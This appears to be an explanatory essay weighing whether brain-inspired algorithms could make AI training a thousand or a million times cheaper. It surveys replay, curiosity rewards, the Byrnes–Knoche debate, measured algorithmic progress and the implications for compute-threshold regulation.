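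A commenter suggested that people might run many simulations unconsciously and much faster than real life, but Byrnes doesn't find this plausible. The speed of replay in rats gives a rough limit on how much practice this could add. If a person replayed the day at 20 times normal speed for all eight hours of sleep, they would add 160 hours of practice to 16 waking hours, or ten times the original experience. Real replay comes in short bursts, so the total should be much smaller. By comparison, EfficientZero V2 trains on each real move about 1,300 times.

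Byrnes is therefore probably right that imagined practice in existing programs isn't a good model of how people learn. As he acknowledges, this objection matters less to an engineer who has few recordings and plenty of chips. His point means that an estimate of training cost should count m as well as k.

### Learning from a single event

The brain can also store information without repetition. Bittner, Magee and colleagues (2017) found that a neuron in a mouse's hippocampus can become a place cell after a single long burst of electrical activity in its dendrites. The burst strengthens synapses that were active up to several seconds before or after it. Neuroscientists call this behavioural-timescale plasticity because the window lasts about as long as a behaviour such as walking down a corridor.

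Ordinary spike-timing-dependent plasticity can't link events a second apart. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the effect of an input that arrives a second early is multiplied by e^(−50), which is practically zero. With a time constant of one second, it is multiplied by e^(−1), or about 37%, so a single reward could strengthen the memory of the path that led to it.

The closest machine counterpart is a memory that stores events directly, without changing a network's weights. Neural Episodic Control, which Pritzel and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, records each situation together with the reward that followed. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored situations and averages their rewards, counting closer matches more. If the closest match led to 10 points and counts for 75% of the average, and another led to 6 points and counts for 25%, it expects 9. The agent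 learned Atari games much faster than DQN at first, but its lead over the best ordinary agents shrank with longer training.

Direct storage is useful when the right answer resembles something the agent has already encountered. It doesn't teach the agent which situations are similar, so it relies on a good internal representation to identify them. In the brain, the hippocampus works with representations that the cortex has built over years. One-shot plasticity might explain how a person remembers where a shop is after one visit, but it is less likely to explain how people learn language from 100 million words.

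### Rewards written in the genome

In December 2025 the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who leads Convergent Research, proposed on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the brain learns quickly because of its reward functions, not its architecture. On this view, the genome encodes many specialised training signals, and different parts of the brain may learn from different signals at different ages. Pain, hunger, curiosity and interest in other people would direct a child's learning towards what matters.

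The right signals could greatly reduce the data an agent needs. Suppose a task takes ten choices in a row, with four options each, and a reward comes only if all ten are right. An agent guessing at random needs about a million attempts to get its first reward. If a signal also follows each right choice, the agent needs about 40 guesses, because it can settle one choice before moving to the next. Programs do so badly at Private Eye for the same reason, since random play almost never earns a reward there.

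The brain has plausible circuits for such signals. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) describes inhibitory neurons that normally prevent the dendrites of other cells from learning. When something important happens, a different group of neurons silences these inhibitory neurons, which lets synapses change. The brain could use this to learn mostly from a few important moments, though it is unclear how much data this would save.

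Researchers have tested curiosity in machines more than any other part of the hypothesis. They give an agent a small bonus for reaching a situation it hasn't seen recently, or one that is rare in its whole experience. DeepMind's Agent57, introduced in 2020, uses both kinds of bonus. It was the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection, including Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier agents often scored zero.

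But Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play, to pass the human level on the last game. Kapturowski and colleagues (2022) later reduced this about 200-fold, to roughly 75 days. Curiosity can let an agent learn a game it otherwise couldn't, but with curiosity alone it still needs far more play than the two hours a person practised. Marblestone's other signals might do more, since a child drawn to faces and voices gets more useful data than one who seeks out anything new. Nobody has built a full set of these signals and measured how much training they save.

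The LessWrong essay replies that evolution found these rewards through a search that lasted hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as one trial. Engineers would have to replace that search with their own ideas, automated search or signals learned from people. The essay predicts that simple drives such as curiosity will be easy to rediscover, but not those that evolution tuned closely to human life. Byrnes, whose theory of innate drives the podcast discussed at length, also doubts that rewards explain much of the gap in sample efficiency. He thinks the main missing piece is a better form of learning with a world model.

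A laboratory would have to do that search only once, as with a learning algorithm. But language models already receive a precise error for every token during pretraining, so they don't lack feedback in the way a game-playing agent does. New rewards are more likely to help in the later stages of training, when a model may work for hours before learning whether it succeeded. Innate rewards like hunger and an interest in faces wouldn't help much there, and there was no evolutionary pressure for a reward that improves theorem proving.

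## How plausible are gains of ten, a thousand or a million times?

World models, replay and curiosity can reduce the data needed to learn games, usually by adding computation. Cutting computation a thousandfold or a millionfold would require a method nobody has built yet. Byrnes makes the most detailed argument that such a method is possible.

### The case for an undiscovered algorithm

In a 2025 post, Byrnes argues that a fairly simple and very general learning algorithm exists. His argument is based on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of roughly 100 million copies of one small circuit, each with about six layers of cells. He thinks the cortex starts out nearly random and learns almost everything it knows. The rules for building it have to fit into the genome, and the brain's design has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet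 people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six layers do, but the theories contradict one another, and simulations based on them have no practical use. Byrnes says a correct theory would yield a program that could see, talk and run a company.

He expects this algorithm to need 1,000 times less computation than developers used to train language models in 2022. Training Chinchilla, a model from that year, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so training the new system would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which one gaming card could perform in three months, as calculated earlier. Grok 4 took over 800,000 times more, so his estimate effectively amounts to the claim of a millionfold gain.

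Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could exist even though no one has found it yet. He admits that people rarely overlook very profitable ideas for years, but he lists some they did overlook, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He argues that the proof need not be complicated, because many proofs look elegant once someone has found them.

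The example has since turned out differently. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 after working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-checked code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone may find a shorter proof, but for now the example suggests that a problem can stay unsolved because its solution is enormous. It also shows that an important result can go unproved for 167 years until the right tool exists, which supports Byrnes's case.

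Another possible reason why nobody has found the algorithm, according to a commenter on his post, is that few people could afford to look until recently. The commenter estimated that a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the middle estimate for a human lifetime, cost around $200,000 in 2025 and would cost $30,000 in 2030. Another commenter was more sceptical, because several newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without clearly beating it. That could mean that little is left to gain except from scale, or that these designs share the same limits because developers train them in the same way.

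The brain is good evidence that training could use much less compute, but not that it could use a million times less. Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's compute implies a reduction of about 500 times relative to Grok 4. Byrnes's figure of 800,000 is higher because he uses a lower estimate and includes an extra factor of 100 that he doesn't explain.

Few people have described a candidate algorithm in enough detail to test. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, proposes training extremely large networks with extremely large steps. With small steps, a network may settle on the first solution that fits its examples, which often means memorising them. Large steps would throw it out of such solutions until it found one that also worked on new data. Branwen predicts that this would save data and computation, but that the network would memorise little and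 perform poorly until near the end of training, so a laboratory could easily stop the run too early and miss the effect.

### Where Knoche and Byrnes disagree

In the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Samuel Knoche reaches the opposite conclusion from Byrnes. He argues that prior knowledge, the brain's size, practice in a world model and evolved rewards together explain most of the gap between how much data brains and neural networks need, and that copying them would mostly take more computation.

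Knoche accepts that some methods save both data and computation, as training on cellular automata did. But he expects developers to use up the easy gains, after which each further saving in data will require more computation. He also doubts that a better optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, will close the gap. Researchers have spent over a decade trying to beat Adam, the usual choice, and newer optimisers such as Muon have improved on it, but not by enough. He thinks training a human-level system will probably take at least 1,000 times more computation than a gaming card can supply.

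Size is the weakest part of his explanation. He estimates that the brain is 15 times as large as Claude Mythos, which is rumoured to have ten trillion parameters. A comment on *Scaling hypothesis 2*, another LessWrong post, points out that under the Chinchilla formula extra size can cut the data needed only roughly tenfold, which is far too little to explain a gap of between a thousand and a million times.

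Another possible explanation is active learning, in which the learner chooses its own examples. Suppose someone has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,000,000 by learning whether other numbers are above or below it. Always asking about the middle of the remaining range takes about 20 questions, while hearing about random numbers could take around a million. This would also save computation, as long as choosing the questions took little of it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that active learning could in theory explain the whole gap, but that children don't seem to choose what they explore nearly well enough for that.

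In the comments on Knoche's essay, Byrnes replied that his main reason for expecting training to need little compute is how little computation the brain seems to do, not sample efficiency. This is a strong reply, because the estimate for a human lifetime already includes the brain's size, its replay and its planning. However much computation those features need, the brain supports them all with perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second. The estimate leaves out only the computation needed for evolution's search and any inefficiency in running the algorithm on a computer.

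Byrnes also thinks Knoche understates how much brains differ from language models. He says that brains do no true imitative learning, which is most of what a language model does in pretraining, and that cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers. Knoche agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for learning a world model continuously. He expects these ideas to need more computation but concedes that he may lack the imagination to see the alternatives.

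### How fast training has improved without copying the brain

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, analyses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The table shows how long each saving would take at those rates.

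| Halving time | 10 times less | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 22 months | 6.1 years | 18.3 years | 36.5 years |

A tenfold saving in a few years would therefore be ordinary progress. A thousandfold saving is plausible within a decade if the central rate continues, though it would come from many changes rather than one discovery.

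Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, notes that two other estimates are almost the same. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, and a study of falling prices for open models gave about threefold. The three figures measure different things, so their agreement may be partly luck. Byrnes considers the usual story of a long series of algorithmic improvements somewhat misleading. He thinks whatever is true in it depends on language models' heavy use of data and computation, and wouldn't apply to a brain-like system.

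Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that "algorithmic progress" normally includes better training data, so part of the gain doesn't come from algorithms. MIT CSAIL reports that the estimate by Ho's team doesn't cover tasks such as coding and mathematics.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, that the computation needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, counting the later stages of training. But a reader of that post objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. If so, matching those models with less computation was easier than improving on the most efficient model would be.

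Engineering can produce a tenfold gain, at least over a model that wasn't especially efficient. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Three changes contributed to this elevenfold reduction: sending each token through only part of the network, using a more compact form of attention, and doing less precise arithmetic where precision didn't matter.

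### Most of the gain appears only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular innovations (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Together, these innovations explained less than a factor of ten, and others described in the published literature explained less than another factor of ten.

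The rest came mainly from two innovations that help more as training runs grow. The more important was the transformer, which replaced LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The other was the Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between model size and data. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates to the largest training runs of 2025 and estimates that innovations whose benefit doesn't grow with scale account for less than 10% of the total gain.

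*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme version of this with a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing. If T is 1,000, the same improvement makes C a hundred times larger. Real progress is less extreme, but the formula shows why an efficiency multiplier needs a stated scale. A group testing brain-inspired methods on small networks could overlook one that works only in large runs. A small laboratory also can't assume that a thousandfold gain at the frontier would make its own small runs a thousand times cheaper.

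### What neuroscience has contributed

AI drew on neuroscience from early on. According to The Transmitter, John von Neumann's 1945 design for a computer cited only one paper, McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* links convolutional networks to the visual cortex. It also links dropout, which switches off random units during training, to the way synapses sometimes fail. In other cases the two fields reached the same idea separately. Computer scientists developed a way to learn from the difference between expected and actual reward independently of the neuroscientists who found that signal in dopamine cells.

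According to the same article, recurrent networks, which have loops as the brain does, seemed the best way to process language until 2017. The transformer then replaced them, so most of the measured gain in efficiency came from a change that made networks less like the brain. Some neuroscientists connect the transformer's attention with how the cortex selects among its inputs, but the resemblance is loose.

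Renato Duarte analysed citations between the two fields in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that the connection was real and growing but narrow, in that much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Gershman (2024) concluded in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that the brain only loosely inspired AI researchers and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page lists two responses to Duarte: citations may miss ideas that people carried between the fields, and the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is substantial.

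Many prominent researchers expect the brain to matter more to AI in future. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called for investment in basic research where neuroscience and AI meet, to speed up progress in AI. Their co-authors included Doris Tsao, who now leads Astera's neuroscience programme, and David Sussillo, who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with Sussillo, describes the two fields as having diverged. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that AI researchers may still have something to learn from neuroscience in the long term. This record doesn't rule out a major discovery, but it contains no example of neuroscience making training a thousand times cheaper.

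### Three impressive comparisons

Several recent brain-inspired systems seem to need far less data or far smaller networks than standard ones. In 2025, the company Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has two modules that update at different speeds, modelled on fast and slow processing in the brain. Its developers report that with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, more than some far larger language models.

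ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, found that the brain-inspired network scored 32% on hidden puzzles. An ordinary transformer of similar size, trained in the same way, came within about five percentage points, so the brain-inspired design made little difference. Much more of the score came from letting the network revise its answer repeatedly. The network had also trained on many altered versions of the worked examples from the same puzzles it then had to solve. The comparison with language models used the same puzzles but did not control for training procedure or network size, so it does not isolate the effect of the design.

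SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a language model whose units send spikes. Its developers reported in 2025 that it performed comparably to open transformers after training on about 150 billion tokens, a small fraction of the usual amount. But they started from the trained weights of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the comparison left out more than 99% of the training data. Counting both stages, the data multiplier at roughly equal performance is slightly below one. SpikingBrain did process very long inputs much faster, but this speeds up running a model rather than training it.

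The company VERSES AI compared AXIOM, its game-playing program, with DreamerV3 on ten simple games, giving each program 10,000 steps of play per game. AXIOM generally scored higher with hundreds of times fewer parameters. This is the fairest of the three comparisons because both programs had the same games and amount of experience. However, AXIOM has a built-in prior that the screen contains separate objects that move and collide in simple ways, while DreamerV3 has to learn this from pixels. The company also designed the games, which consist of such objects. The result is good evidence that the right prior can greatly reduce the data needed, but it doesn't show that the same approach would work for language or ordinary video.

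### Research done by AI

Past rates of improvement mostly reflect research done by people. In its November 2026 report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast as the central estimate, a thousandfold saving would take 3.3 years instead of 6.6. However, METR measured the models' abilities rather than the computation needed to train them, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

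Byrnes predicted in 2025 that language models would remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library, and would not find the new algorithm on their own. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis makes that prediction less convincing. Still, a computer can check a proof directly, whereas researchers have to train a network with a new learning algorithm to find out how good it is. If the algorithm's advantage appears only at scale, testing it requires a large training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore argues that even a large algorithmic advance might bring limited gains until developers had enough computation to use it.

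Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past rates, and says the same finding could support arguments for or against runaway progress, depending on other assumptions. A doubling of the rate is a reason to shorten the times in the table, but it is little evidence of whether a single discovery could produce a millionfold gain.

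### What a thousandfold saving would do to compute rules

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need the most oversight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53, from 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The table shows what would happen if a developer could match Grok 4 with less computation. It uses the commenter's price of $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

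| Saving | Training FLOP | Cost | Over the EU threshold | Over California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 | $330 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10 times | 5 × 10^25 | $33 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 times | 5 × 10^23 | $330,000 | No | No |
| 1,000,000 times | 5 × 10^20 | $330 | No | No |

If training took a thousandth of the computation, a small company could train such a model without reaching either threshold. The largest developers would probably use as much computation as before to train more capable models, so the rules would still cover them. Legislators could lower the thresholds, but a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover even GPT-3, a model from 2020.

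Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train a superintelligent system once the algorithm is known. Knowing where the large data centres are and what they run would then help only slightly. He thinks the work leading to the discovery consists of small experiments that researchers publish openly, and that governments are very unlikely to regulate it. Governments would also have little time to rewrite the rules, since he expects at most about two years between the first results that seem relevant and superintelligence. Another commenter on his post worried that limits on computation could bring the discovery forward, because companies that couldn't train larger models would look harder for better methods.

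Knoche thinks compute rules will probably stay relevant, because the known ways to save data need more computation. The research on scale partly supports him, because if the best algorithms work only in large runs, small groups gain less from learning about them. Forethought makes the related point that trying to limit algorithmic progress without also limiting computation would probably fail. Knoche is less confident about rules for running models, because a system that took a data centre to train might later run on a gaming card.
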